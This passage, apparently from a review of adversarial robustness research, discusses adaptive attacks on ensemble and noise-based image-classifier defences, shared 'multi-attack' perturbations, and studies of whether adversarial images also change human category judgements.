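| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

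This and a second attack together reduced the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. The defence had mostly hidden the direction to the boundary without moving the boundary far away. These results come from 100 images and don't cover the three-network version or the one with adversarial training, whose models and training code were not public.

Before it was corrected, the attack gave a robustness close to zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that each round started from the previous round's output, so the perturbations could reach 160/255. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, which is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 13.6% but well below the original 48%.

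Stalder and colleagues also use noise, combined with a filter that smooths an image while keeping its edges. In their analysis, noise helps when the wrong region near the original image is a thin filament, because a random shift will probably move the attacked image out of it, but it fails against a large ball. The filter pulls the attacked image back towards its original position, which helps when the wrong region is near the limit of the permitted distance but not when it is close to the original image. The combination should cover more cases than either part alone.

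The combination outperformed each part against every attack they tried on a standard CIFAR-10 network. On the large adversarially trained network, robust accuracy fell from 74.32% to 73.00% under a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences. They suspect that the filter causes some gradient masking, though they still saw a benefit under an attack built to avoid this masking. Given what happened to the multi-resolution defence, the 74.32% should count as provisional until other researchers have tested it with their own attacks.

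### Multi-attacks on defended networks

Plain averaging appears to be the only defence anyone has tested against multi-attacks, in Fort's experiment with up to ten small networks. Chen and colleagues' multi-target generator has been tested against defences, including six robustly trained networks, but it makes a new perturbation for each picture, so these were not multi-attacks. Against one network whose input was blurred by Gaussian smoothing, it produced the chosen class 53% of the time.

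Multi-attacks within the usual size limit need no special defence. If no perturbation within 8/255 changes a picture's label, a shared perturbation within that limit can't either. For a model with a robust accuracy of 75.28%, about 120 of 160 random CIFAR-10 test images should keep their correct labels under any shared perturbation of that size. A smoothing guarantee covers shared perturbations for the same reason.

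Fort's perturbations were larger than 8/255, so robust accuracy at that size doesn't predict how well a robust network would withstand them. To find out, one could run the same multi-attack on an ordinary and an adversarially trained network at several size limits, and compare the largest batches in which the network assigns every picture its target class.

### Human vision

Small changes to an image can alter people's judgements too, although people are the usual standard for robust vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained ResNet50 networks to compute perturbations of photographs. They showed people each altered picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

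With an L2 limit of 30, untargeted perturbations led people to choose a category other than the original in about 90% of their answers. Targeted perturbations led them to choose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Neither perturbations from an ordinary network nor blending in part of a photograph from the target category made people more likely to choose that category. The targeted method also worked on photographs from other sources (51% to 55%) and on random noise (70%), although the pictures made from noise were unconvincing for some categories.

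Gaziv and colleagues conclude that any picture has "wormholes" nearby, meaning small changes that lead people to perceive very different categories. The result is good evidence that such changes exist for many pictures, but whether they count as small depends on the comparison. In 150,528 dimensions, a change with an L2 length of 30 is about 20/255 per value, roughly five times the usual ImageNet limit. It is also about 30 times Carlini and Wagner's average distance to a random target class, though they used a different network and classes. But 30 is less than a fifth of the typical distance between two random points of the input cube. The regions that people assign to other categories therefore seem fairly close to ordinary photographs, but much further away than the regions that a standard network assigns to other categories.

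The true distances for people could be shorter, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement and the networks are only a substitute. It is also debatable whether these answers are errors. If a perturbation adds enough cat-like features to an image of a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable answer.

Fort noticed something similar within the standard limit of 8/255. A lecture audience saw two pictures that had fooled the multi-resolution defence and, given a short list of classes, mostly labelled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the network had. Two selected pictures are weak evidence, but they suggest that some of the changes robustness tests count as successful attacks may also change people's answers. Stalder and colleagues cite an estimate that human accuracy under such attacks is only about 90%. If that is right, 100% would be the wrong target for a network.

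Later work gives reason to doubt that robust networks share people's categories. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 images, each designed so that two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed about it. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched their choices 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority choice among other people matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

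The classifiers' average score had to be 50%, since every answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. But a classifier that shared people's boundaries could have scored about 86%, and none did better than the others. Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer comparison because they weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The more robust of these networks were no closer to people.

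The two studies are compatible because they examine different parts of the input space. Adversarial training controls a network's labels only near its training photographs. A robust network can therefore learn directions that matter to people without placing its boundaries where people do, especially for images as unusual as the ones Reznik and colleagues used.

Gaziv and colleagues made a separate perturbation for each picture and target, so their results don't show that a single perturbation could make people put many pictures in different categories. This would probably be hard, because in the half-space model with perpendicular directions, a hundred pictures that each need a perturbation of length 30 would together need one of length 300. That is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about three quarters of the full brightness range.
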